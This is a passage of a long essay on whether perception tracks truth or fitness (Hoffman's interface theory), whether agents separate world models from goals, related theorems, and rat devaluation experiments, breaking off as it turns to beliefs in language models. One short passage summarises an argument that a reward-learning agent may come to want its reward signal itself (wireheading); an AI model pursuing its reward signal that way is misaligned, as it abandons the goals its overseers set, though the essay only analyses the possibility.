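In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez reconstructs a version of Hoffman's model with four categories. The animal chooses among three resources, each with a measurable quality between 0 and 1, and the payoff peaks at a quality of 0.5. The best interface gets an average payoff of 0.675, and the best order-preserving perceiver gets only 0.479. But the model makes the animal prefer whichever category ranks highest. If the quality is a banana's ripeness, an order-preserving animal has to prefer black bananas to yellow ones. An animal with three ordered categories, divided at 0.3 and 0.7, would average about 0.63 if free to prefer the middle one. So most of the gap between the interface and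 the order-preserving perceiver comes from the rule for choosing rather than from what the animal perceives.

### One set of senses, several goals

The frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. Suppose feeding has a payoff of 30 at the lowest salinity level and 3 less at each level above it. The frog that sorts pools by how good they are for eggs can't use its colours to choose where to eat, because its red pools and its green pools both have an average feeding payoff of 15.

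| Levels the frog sees as one colour | Laying eggs | Feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| 1 to 7 | 11.4 | 18.8 | 15.1 |

If a frog lays eggs as often as it feeds, the second frog does better, and no other way of dividing the 11 levels between two colours would beat it. The second frog's perception is veridical in Hoffman's sense, although selection rewarded only payoffs.

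A payoff that falls steadily favours an ordered division from the start, so Berke and colleagues excluded such payoffs from their simulations. They kept Hoffman's 11 quantities and two colours, and began each simulation with 1,000 agents, each with colours assigned to the quantities at random. In each generation, an agent made 100 choices among two to 11 resources. Its preference could depend on which payoff function applied, such as red for one goal and green for another, but the quantities that looked red stayed the same within its lifetime. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with a 0.1 per cent chance that each quantity's colour would switch.

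The study tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, with 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. Only about 1 per cent of the possible strategies are veridical. With one function, a veridical strategy ended up the most common in 8 per cent of simulations, usually because the best quantities happened to lie towards one end of the range. The figure was 12 per cent with five functions, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

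The need for hundreds of goals gives Hoffman little support, because Berke and colleagues drew the functions at random, so many were alike. In a second set of simulations, they used only two functions and varied the overlap between them. When the two were nearly identical, 90 per cent of simulations produced an interface. When they overlapped by about half, 91 per cent produced veridical perception, and when they overlapped by about a tenth, all of them did.

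The winners were veridical only in a modest sense, since most could only tell the lower half of the scale from the upper half. The result also requires neighbouring quantities to have similar payoffs, as otherwise their order would be useless. An animal that could perceive more dimensions than it had goals might use each dimension for a single goal. Berke and colleagues accept that the interface theory may be right about a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

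### Hoffman's answer about changing goals

Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already considered organisms with many fitness functions. According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Singh saw "no principled reason" why more functions should make perception truer, but left the question open until someone had built detailed models.

In their paper on the theorem, Prakash and colleagues answer a similar objection, that fitness functions change over time. They reply that both strategies face the same function at any given moment, so Fitness-only keeps its advantage. That is correct, but only because Fitness-only can recalculate. Suppose the animal's needs change, so that food A is now worth 3, food B 20 and food C 4. Percept 1 is then worth 15 and percept 2 is worth 7. An animal that still had the probability of each food could work this out and switch to percept 1. An animal whose senses gave it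 only the old totals, 5 and 6.6, would keep choosing percept 2. So the reply works for an animal that represents the state of the world and combines it with its current needs, but not for one that perceives only payoffs.

Martínez reaches a similar conclusion from a model based on the choices of bark beetles. The beetle can respond to what it senses in two ways, and which is better depends on a context that its sensory system doesn't detect. The sensory system therefore can't sort things by payoff. The most useful signal it can send is about the thing itself, and another part of the beetle can combine that signal with information about the context. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for very simple creatures that act on a single cue.

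Even a single need can create this problem. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, cites an objection by the psychologist Barton Anderson about animals that have to keep a quantity such as salt within limits. Too much and too little are both bad but call for opposite responses. An animal that perceived only how bad its condition was wouldn't know whether to look for salt or water.

Dalla Riva's preprint also explains mathematically why Berke's simulations came out as they did. The explanation assumes that an animal has the same percepts for every task and uses them to estimate what each state is worth. Merging two states into one percept is harmless if they have equal value in every task the animal faces. Otherwise, it adds an error that grows with the average squared difference between their values. For the frog, salinity levels 3 and 9 are both worth 10 for eggs, but 24 and 6 for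 feeding. If the frog can't tell them apart, its best estimate of their value for feeding is 15, which is wrong by 9 every time.

An animal with enough percepts should therefore distinguish exactly those states whose difference matters to some task it regularly faces. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality. It is weaker than seeing the world as it is, since an animal may merge states whose difference never matters to it. For a single goal, it also implies a weaker conclusion than Hoffman's. An animal with enough percepts does just as well by distinguishing every state as by sorting states by payoff, so selection favours neither (unless extra percepts use more energy).

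Dalla Riva's simulations suggest that the variety of tasks matters more than their number. With 11 states and 11 percepts, about 63 per cent of agents came to distinguish every state when the tasks clearly separated all the states. In four of the other five kinds of environment, in which some pairs of states hardly ever differed in value, almost none did. Increasing the number of tasks per generation made little difference.

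### Do goals change what we see?

All these replies assume that perception stays the same when goals change. If the frog could see salinity one way when laying eggs and another way when hungry, selection could tune each way of seeing to its own payoff, and Hoffman's conclusion would hold for each.

Berke and colleagues defend the assumption that human vision is unaffected by what we believe or want. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even after we have measured them. A well-known experiment seemed to show that goals and costs do affect vision, because people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, as if the effort of the climb changed what they saw. But when later experimenters gave participants a different explanation for the backpack, the effect disappeared, which suggests that the first participants had guessed what the researchers expected. Berke and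 colleagues argue that similar mistakes explain many other such reports, though they acknowledge that the question remains controversial. I think the backpack studies are good evidence against this one effect, but they don't rule out that an animal's desires can sometimes alter what it perceives.

A permanent distortion in the senses could also evolve because it is useful. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) mentions Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, which sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and so escapes in time. It also says that Adrienne Prettyman has described real cases, in which systematic errors in human spatial vision help us to tell things apart. These cases count against the view that evolution always makes perception accurate. But if the errors are useful because they make real differences easier to see, they hardly support the view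 that we perceive only payoffs.

### What counts as perceiving truly?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, among other critics, thinks Hoffman has misunderstood what it means for perception to be veridical. We have to know what a percept represents before we can call it false. The frog's green might mean "good for eggs", in which case it is true of every pool from level 4 to level 8, and the frog that sorts by payoff perceives as accurately as the frog that sorts by amount. On this view, Hoffman's simulations compare animals that perceive different truths. The animals that perceive payoffs unsurprisingly win, because selection rewards only payoffs.

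Hoffman's definition offers a partial answer. He calls perception veridical if it preserves the structure of some part of the objective world, such as the order of amounts. If a frog perceives only payoffs, its perception doesn't preserve that order, but the frog then lacks information about salinity rather than being mistaken about it. Similarly, a blue computer icon would mislead us only if its colour meant that the file was blue.

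The difference between the two frogs matters whichever theory we use to decide what a percept means. If green means only "good for eggs", a single state combines the condition of the water with what the frog needs from it, and neither can change without the other. A frog for which green means "fresh" can use the same percept for laying eggs, for feeding, and for a need its ancestors never had.

### Does the theory undermine its own evidence?

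In Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), Hoffman writes that space, time, physical objects and causality are a "species-specific adaptation, not an insight". But biologists learned about evolution by observing physical objects in space and time, such as fossils and finches. If these observations don't show what the world is like, it is hard to see why we should believe the theory of evolution, on which Hoffman's argument depends. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* calls Hoffman's theory self-contradictory for a related reason. It argues that he and his colleagues take a sound claim about evolution so far that it implies nobody could know anything except that their own mind exists.

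The abstract of *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), the published paper on the theorem, suggests one reply. It states that if we assume perception involves inferring the state of the objective world, then a strategy that doesn't try to estimate that state does better. Because the claim is conditional, Hoffman can say that he is using his opponents' assumptions to show what follows from them, and that he doesn't have to believe them himself.

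This is a legitimate form of argument, and it protects the theorem, which is mathematical. It helps the interface theory less, because that theory makes a positive claim about how selection shaped our senses. Hoffman could try to state the claim in terms of anything that varies and reproduces, without mentioning animals or space. But whether selection favours an interface depends on how many goals share the same senses and how different those goals are, and we know about animals' goals only from watching them, as people have watched frogs feed and lay eggs.

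## Must a system that acts well keep its model of the world apart from its goals?

A frog that sees pools only as good or bad for eggs uses one state for both the saltiness of the water and what the frog needs from it. This is a handicap when the frog gets hungry and its needs change. But many animals and machines combine the two this way and do well enough.

### States that describe and direct at once

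Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) describes representations that both indicate how things are and direct action, and names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A rabbit's thump indicates that danger is near and sends other rabbits to cover. A bee's dance indicates where nectar is and sends other bees there. Millikan argues that these signals are more primitive than beliefs and desires, not combinations of the two. A rabbit that hears a thump doesn't have to infer that it should hide from a belief about danger and a wish for safety. People use such signals too. A parent who tells a child that we don't eat peas with our fingers is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do.

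A pushmi-pullyu state is quick, and it can adapt to circumstances, as the dance does when the nectar is somewhere else. But it ties information to one use. Suppose a rustle puts a female animal into a state that both indicates a predator and makes her run. If she later has young and would do better to lure the predator away from them, she needs to register the predator without running. Mothers could evolve a separate link from rustles to luring, but each further need would require another link.

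### A record of what has paid

Some computer programs learn by trial and error and store only a value for how good each act has been in each situation. After each attempt, the program moves that value part of the way towards the value of the latest result. It keeps no record of what the act led to.

Suppose an animal learns like this and can go left to food, which is worth 10 to it, or right to salt, which is worth nothing while the animal has enough. After many trips the stored values are 10 and 0, and the animal goes left. If it then runs short of salt, salt becomes worth 20, but the animal still goes left because nothing in it records that there is salt on the right. If it sometimes tries the right path anyway, each visit moves that path's stored value a tenth of the remaining way towards 20. The value is 2 after one visit and passes 10 only after the seventh.

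The forum post *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an arrangement that avoids this delay, and suggests that brains use it. Some parts of the brain learn to predict what a plan will lead to, such as eating salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem get information about the body's needs directly from the body, and use it to make plans more or less attractive. When salt runs low, every plan expected to lead to salt immediately becomes attractive. An animal could also learn from rewards alone to eat when hungry and stop when full, but only with more trial and error. The anatomy is a conjecture, but psychologists can test whether an animal adjusts this way by changing what a reward is worth to it.

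Even in this arrangement, desires depend on the model of the world, because the animal learns to want things that its model represents. It could represent salt without wanting it, but to have a learned desire for salt, rather than a mere craving, it must represent salt in some way.

### Goals written as expectations

In active inference, a theory from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, an agent's goals are prior expectations about what it will sense. An animal that needs a body temperature of 38 degrees expects to feel 38 degrees, and acts to make its sensations match. The natural logarithm of an outcome's prior probability serves as its utility. If the animal gives one outcome a prior of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first has the higher utility by log 9, or about 2.2. The animal also favours acts that reduce its uncertainty.

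Even if desires are described as expectations, a cold animal needs two different kinds of expectation. It has to predict that it will cool to 35 degrees if it stays in the shade, or it would have no reason to move. It also has to keep expecting to be at 38 degrees, or it would settle for being cold. The first expectation has to change with the evidence and the second has to resist it, which is how philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires. Programs that use active inference write both as probabilities, but they commonly store the preferred observations in one list and the probabilities that describe the world in others. If the animal's needs change, a programmer can replace the first list and leave the rest alone.

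### Could a desire be a belief about what is good?

Some philosophers think moral judgements are both beliefs and desires, or what J. E. J. Altham called "besires". On this view, a woman who judges that she ought to help is in a single state that can be true or false and that also moves her to help. The usual objection is that depression can take away the motivation and leave the judgement, so there must have been two states. A defender can reply that the depressed woman no longer sees the situation in quite the same way.

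In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis attacked a related view, that desiring A to some degree is believing, to the same degree, that A would be good. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the desirability of A is an average over the ways in which A could be true, so learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. If the desire is a belief that A would be good, learning A can't change that belief either. A and "A would be good" would therefore have to be independent, and stay independent whatever the agent learned.

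Lewis showed that learning something can make the probability that an act would be good differ from that probability conditional on doing the act. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that she will take a job and 1/2 that taking it would be good, and treats these as independent. The four combinations each have a probability of 1/4. She then learns only that at least one of the two propositions is true, which leaves three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. For her, the probability that taking the job would be good is now 2/3, but it would fall to 1/2 if she learned that she will take it.

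Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit replied that the proposition that counts as "A would be good" might depend on what the agent believes. In any case, Lewis's argument shows that a rational agent's desires can't simply be degrees of belief in a fixed list of propositions about what is good. It doesn't rule out a single brain structure that functions as both a belief and a desire, as Millikan's signals do.

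### What separation buys

Suppose an animal knows 100 places and has 20 needs. It must store 2,000 entries if it keeps a separate response for every combination of place and need, but only 120 if it keeps one entry for what each place offers and one for what each need requires.

Real places differ in more than one way. If an animal with 20 needs records five features, such as food, water and shade, for each of 100 places, and how much each feature matters to each need, it stores 500 + 100 = 600 entries. Storing a linked response for each need in each place would take 2,000. When the animal finds a new place, it has to learn only five facts instead of 20 responses. But an animal with three needs would store only 300 linked responses, compared with 500 + 15 = 515 separate entries. With separate entries, it would also need a way to combine them whenever it acted.

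In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny calls a representation decoupled if it tracks some feature of the world without being tied to a particular response. He thinks other animals did much to make such representations useful. Predators hide and prey disguise themselves, so no single cue is dependable, and a fact about a rival may matter for fighting, mating and forming alliances. Sterelny finds it harder to explain why animals should represent their goals. An animal could have a decoupled map of its surroundings and still let thirst or fear determine where it goes, without representing a goal. An argument for separate beliefs therefore doesn't by itself establish separate desires.

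Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment, meaning one whose conditions vary. Varying conditions are a good reason for behaviour to vary, but a simple rule such as fleeing at a rustle achieves that too. A record of the world shared across goals becomes worthwhile when the animal's needs also vary. Varying needs also made perception more accurate in Berke's simulations.

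In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, Papineau suggests that people's ability to form accurate beliefs on many subjects began as a by-product of the abilities to work out means to ends and to understand minds. He thinks selection may later have favoured it directly. He also notes that we have words, such as "knowledge", for judging beliefs by their reliability alone. If a man spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden, we think he has wasted his time, but we don't deny that he knows how many there are.

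### When wants distort beliefs

If many goals rely on the same belief, a goal that distorts the belief can harm all the others, and often itself. Suppose an animal dreads predators so much that it divides the odds of meeting one by ten. When the true chance is 0.05, it estimates about 0.005. It then values staying at −0.26 and fleeing at −1, so it stays, and its dread has made it more likely to be caught.

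An agent that plans also has to distinguish making something true from making itself believe it. Suppose a mother wants her children to be safe, and could take a pill that would convince her that they are. If she planned by choosing whatever would make her believe they are safe, she would take the pill. She refuses because her present model predicts that the children would be in just as much danger afterwards. She uses her goal to choose between predicted futures, but it must not affect the predictions.

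An agent that learns from rewards faces a comparable danger, which is that it may come to want the reward signal itself. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that this is possible but not inevitable. A child learns early that sweets predict certain rewards. When she later learns that some signal in her brain predicts the same rewards, she already expects them, so learning does little to make her want the signal too.

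### Estimating first and deciding afterwards

Control engineers have proved the separation principle, which states that, under certain conditions, the best controller can estimate the state of the world without regard to its goals. The proof assumes that the next state depends linearly on the current state and the controller's action, that measurements depend linearly on the state, that all the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), and that the objective is quadratic. The best controller then has two parts. Engineers can design the first, which estimates the state, without knowing the objective. The second multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers, which don't depend on how noisy the measurements are.

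A single step shows why. Suppose a pilot estimates that her boat is μ metres to the right of the channel's centre, and the variance of her estimate is v. She moves the boat by u metres, where a negative u means left. The cost is the square of the boat's final distance from the centre, plus r × u² for fuel. On average this comes to

(μ + u)² + v + r × u²

The uncertainty v adds the same amount whatever she does, so she should choose u = −μ ÷ (1 + r). If μ is 6 and r is 0.5, she moves 4 metres to the left. If fuel becomes more expensive and r rises to 2, she uses the same estimate but moves only 2 metres.

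Suppose there are now rocks on the right. Straying right is then worse than straying left by the same distance, so the less certain the pilot is of her position, the further left she should aim. She now needs the probability of each possible position, not just a best estimate. But she can still work out these probabilities without thinking about the rocks.

Separation fails more seriously if she can remember only one fact about her position, because the fact most worth remembering then depends on where the rocks are. A frog with only two colours has the same problem. In 1968, the engineer Hans Witsenhausen found another kind of failure in a problem where two controllers act in turn with different information. Even with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, the best rules are not linear, because the first controller can pass information to the second through its action.

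The principle also doesn't show that a good controller must have two parts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this point about the classical results in general. They show that an optimal controller can work from beliefs, but not that it must. The pilot's autopilot might store only the 4, the result of dividing 6 by 1.5, and it would steer well until the price of fuel changed.

### The good regulator

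Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby seemed to prove something stronger in their 1970 paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." In their theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of these always give the same response to the same state, and they counted this rule for matching responses to states as a model of the system.

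Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. It also counts some very poor models as models. Richens and Everitt (2024) observe in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the regulator's rule for choosing actions could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state. A predictable outcome can also be a bad one, as when a room is always freezing.

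Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, about how an observer can interpret a system. Suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The observer lists pairs of thermostat state and room temperature. Every temperature on the list is within this range, and no listed pair ever leads to an unlisted one. If the list pairs the "heating" state only with temperatures below 22 degrees, the observer can interpret that state as a belief that the room is below 22. The theorem is that a system can keep to its goal if and only if an observer can attribute beliefs to it that change consistently with its acts and sensor readings, and that always imply that the goal is being met.

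The observer attributes beliefs and goals by two separate rules, and only the rule for beliefs has to be consistent with incoming evidence. But the system itself may have no parts that correspond to these rules. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can interpret that state as an unchanging belief that all is well with the door. They accept that such a model is trivial, and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. So their theorem applies to everything that does its job, but it doesn't show that doing a job well requires more than a trivial model.

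### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to act well when conditions change. They consider single decisions that don't affect the facts they depend on, such as a diagnosis. The agent is told what has changed and must choose almost as well as possible without practice. A change may fix a variable at some value, alter it by a rule, or be picked at random from several such changes with known probabilities.

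They prove that if an agent can do this for all such changes, its choices contain a causal model of its environment. For almost all decisions of this kind, an observer who knows the agent's utilities can work out from its choices how the variables that influence the outcome affect one another, and with what probabilities. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, the model is slightly inaccurate and may leave out weak causes.

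Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. If the treatment was a drug that lowers fever, she has to know that infection causes fever and not the reverse. Otherwise she might take a normal temperature as evidence that a patient's infection is gone.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Suppose one rustle in 100 in a meadow comes from a predator. Fleeing and staying have the same utilities as before, so an animal should flee only if the chance of a predator is above 0.02. Now suppose that, with known probability q, a keeper puts a predator there if none has come. The chance of a predator is then q + (1 − q) × 0.01, which passes 0.02 when q is about 0.0101. An observer who sees the animal begin to flee at that value of q can calculate that the chance without the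 keeper is 0.01.

This test can reveal the complacent animal's false belief, which earlier tests missed because its desires compensated for it. In this meadow, the animal puts the chance of a predator at 0.001, and its utilities when a predator is there are ten times the accurate animal's. Without the keeper, it correctly stays. If the keeper intervenes with probability 0.005, the true chance is about 0.015 and it should still stay. But the complacent animal puts the chance at 0.006, values staying at −3.0 and fleeing at about −1.0, and runs. Its desires offset a prior that is ten times too low, but they also exaggerate the danger from the keeper, about which it has accurate news. It would choose correctly only if it distorted that news in the same way.

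Few agents could pass the whole test, since it requires coping with known changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to have less complete models. They also prove a converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can find the best decision for any utility that depends on the model's variables, so the same model can be used for any number of goals.

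### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider agents that face many different goals in a world whose rules don't change. The world has a finite number of states. The agent can observe every state, can reach each one from any other, and always has at least two possible actions. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

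Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door 70 per cent of the time. The robot will push the door 100 times and has to choose between two goals, having it open at most k times or having it open more than k times. It should choose "more than k" if k is 69 or less and "at most k" if k is 70 or more. An observer who offers the robot this choice for each k can see where it switches and infer that the probability is about 0.7.

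Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover every probability P of moving from one state to another in this way, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent needs about twice as many steps for the same error bound. In an experiment with 20 states and five acts, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything, and requires only goals made up of two different subgoals.

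Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only ever has to reach its goal in the next step, even perfect choices need not put any limits on these probabilities. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than pulling, the agent should push, whether pushing works 90 per cent of the time or 20.

Nayebi extends these results to agents that do well on average and may choose at random, and finds a similar limit for bets. To bet correctly on whether an event will happen, an agent needs to know only whether the event's probability is above one half. To learn the probability itself, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between that bet and lotteries with known odds.

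### Containing a model without storing one

These theorems show that certain agents contain accurate information about the world, but not that they store it separately from their goals. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan. An agent could, for example, be a huge table that lists the best act for every state and every goal. We could work out from the entries for the right goals that a door opens 70 per cent of the time, but no single entry stands for that fact. If the door became stiffer, a great many entries would have to change. The table contains a model of the world, but nobody could correct its belief about the door in one place while leaving its goals unchanged.

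No real agent could store such a table. With 20 states, there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten states, and each could be a goal. Limited memory is therefore a better reason than the theorems to expect an agent with many goals to have a shared model. But it is only a reason to expect some sharing, because an agent might share information among similar goals and keep separate responses for the rest.

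An agent with one goal needs much less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider worlds with n states and m acts, and assume that all such worlds are equally likely. They prove that the best policy for a single reward function gives exactly n × log₂ m bits of information about the world. For 20 states and five acts, this is about 46 bits, just enough to write down one act for each state. A full description of such a world contains 1,900 independent probabilities.

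An agent that can't observe everything also needs a memory, and Nayebi shows how much it loses without one. Suppose a predator is near with probability 0.8 after one series of sounds and 0.2 after another, and both end in silence. An animal that ends up in the same internal state after either series has to bet the same way. Averaged over the two cases, its chance of success is 37.5 per cent lower than the best possible. Nayebi also derives a kind of "modularity" from doing well on several groups of tasks, but this means only that the agent's memory preserves the distinctions each group requires, not that beliefs and goals are in different parts of the agent.

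### Keeping only what matters for value

Even when a system plans with a model, the model can leave out whatever doesn't affect the system's goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) states that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. Julian Schrittwieser and his colleagues at DeepMind described an example, the program MuZero, in 2020. They trained its model to predict rewards, good moves and how well the game would go, but not what the board would look like. MuZero plays chess, shogi and Go extremely well, although they didn't give its model the rules.

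Christopher Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent if they give the same results when an agent uses them to evaluate a given set of policies. In a 2020 paper, they showed that as the set of policies and the ways of valuing outcomes grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. A model that only has to serve one purpose can therefore be very unlike the world.

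Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, argue that predicting too much can make decisions worse. They study AI agents that write many versions of a machine-learning program and keep the best. Running one version can take hours, so some agents use a language model to predict the result of a run. Lee and colleagues instead train a selector to estimate only which of two versions would score higher. They prove that predicting the run first can't beat the best possible direct choice from the same inputs, because the prediction adds no new evidence.

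Their proof that prediction can do harm uses a simple model. Suppose one version succeeds with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3. Each run also produces ten irrelevant signals, each of which is "on" with probability 0.1 for the first version and 0.9 for the second. If the model has only one number per version to predict all 11 results, the best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for the first version and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for the second, so the model picks the worse version. A model with a separate number for success would choose correctly, so the harm comes from the simple model's lack of capacity.

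After training on 5,000 pairs of programs, the selector chose the better one in 79.4 per cent of 12,438 new pairs, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for general-purpose language models. But those models had not trained on the 5,000 pairs, and the selector scored only 54.5 per cent before training, so much of its advantage may come from the training rather than from skipping the prediction. The selector is also trained to compare programs in only one respect. If its users also wanted to compare how much memory programs need, they would have to retrain it, whereas an accurate prediction of the whole run would already include memory use.

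## What do experiments show about animals and language models?

The selector that compares programs by their scores needs retraining whenever its users' goals change. Psychologists have tested animals in much the same way for almost a century. They change what an animal wants, or what it has reason to believe, and watch whether its behaviour adjusts before it can learn from new results. If it does, the animal probably stored some information about the world separately from its goals.

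### A maze without food

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group always found food at the end and another never did. A third group found nothing for the first ten days, and went into almost as many blind alleys as the rats that never found food. From the eleventh day on, this group found food too. Within a day or two of their first meal, they went into about as few blind alleys as the rats that had found food from the start.

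The rats can't have learned the maze's 14 turns from a single meal. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout earlier but had no reason to use it until then. Psychologists call this latent learning. A program that stored only how much food each turn had led to would have learned nothing in the first ten days, because no turn led to food.

One can also explain the result without a map. Even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer mistakes as the days went by, perhaps because they disliked dead ends or because leaving the maze was itself a reward. Small rewards like these could have built weak habits of turning the right way, and the food could then have made the rats act on those habits more vigorously.

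### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation makes a familiar reward unpleasant. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the effect in rats in 1981. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats first learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make half of them dislike that food, either by letting them eat their fill of it or by pairing it with illness. The other half go through the same procedure with a food they never earned by pressing. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but it no longer produces food.

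After moderate training, the rats that have come to dislike the food press less. They can't have learned to do this by pressing and getting food they dislike, because the test provides no food. They seem to combine two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

A full animal might press less for any reward, so *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* tested each mouse twice, once after 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food it had earned and once after 45 minutes with another flavour. The mice consumed similar amounts on both days, but those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

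The sight of the lever might still put the animal off by reminding it of the food, even if the animal didn't know that pressing produces food. Dickinson and colleagues dealt with this possibility in 1996 by using a single pole, which rats pushed left for one food and right for another. When one food lost its value, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. The pole was the same whichever way they pushed, so the sight of it can't explain the difference.

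Experimenters can also break the link between pressing a lever and getting food without making the food less desirable. Suppose that food comes only after a press, with probability 0.05 in any given second. The experimenter then starts delivering free food with probability 0.05 in every second without a press. A press is followed by food as often as before but no longer makes food more likely, and rats press less. This procedure, called contingency degradation, targets the belief and leaves the desire alone. It is weaker evidence of separation than devaluation, though, because the rats can learn to press less by experiencing the new arrangement. Free food also gives them something else to do, such as waiting at the food tray.

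### When animals stop adjusting

Adams also found that heavily trained rats keep pressing the lever for a food they now dislike. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reproduces his procedure with a simulated agent that values the food at 1 during training and −1 after it is paired with poison. Psychologists call the overtrained rat's pressing a habit, meaning that the lever triggers it whatever the food is now worth. The rat may still believe that pressing brings food, and dislike that food, without either state affecting what it does.

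More training doesn't always have this effect. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained three groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less when the food lost its value. The insensitivity after 2 days is hard to explain as a habit formed by repetition. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats with at least 100 training sessions still responded less for alcohol after drinking some. Iguchi's rats could earn food about once a minute however fast they pressed, whereas these rats earned alcohol according to how many responses they made, which gave them more reason to keep track of what responding achieved.

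People are even harder to train into habits in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. Some of them tried to repeat an earlier study in which people who had pressed keys for M&Ms or Fritos for three days, instead of one, seemed to keep pressing regardless of which snack they still wanted.

Even a clear failure to adjust is ambiguous. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the procedure doesn't make the reward unattractive enough. The failure may also come from the subject's beliefs. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) discusses patients whose behaviour Gillan and colleagues had partly attributed to an overreliance on habit. These patients knew less about which response earned which outcome, so they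 may have lacked the information they needed to adjust.

### A sudden taste for salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge changed a desire more abruptly in 2013. Their rats learned that one lever appeared just before a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and they shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium. When the lever next appeared, without any salt, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never been short of sodium before and so had never tasted salt when they needed it.

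A learner that stored only how good or bad the lever had been would have avoided it. The rats must therefore have stored the lever's link with salt, which they could use once they needed salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that rats also respond more for salt the first time they are short of it.

On Berridge's theory, which *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates, a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts, and the strength of the attraction depends on the state of the body. He therefore doesn't think the rat has to reason that the lever will get it salt. The theory fits the nibbling, which never produced any salt. It also fits experiments described in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which salt-deprived rats drank a bitter or sour liquid that had once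 contained salt but no longer did.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* shows that this may require little more than adding a measure of how far the body is from its ideal state to an ordinary trial-and-error learner. Suppose a sip of salt water raises sodium by one unit. The sip counts as a reward for an animal four units short, because it reduces the gap, and as a punishment for an animal that already has the right amount, because it creates one.

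The salt experiment is good evidence that rats store information separately from need, and weaker evidence that they plan. Whether the stored link between lever and salt counts as a belief depends partly on whether it can be mistaken. If salt stopped following the lever, the rats would presumably unlearn the link in time, however much they needed salt, and a belief should respond to evidence in this way.

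### What would count as a belief in a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers can inspect and alter. Herrmann and Levinstein argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that this access makes up for a lack of behavioural evidence. Researchers can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but they can't pay a language model, and money might not motivate it anyway.

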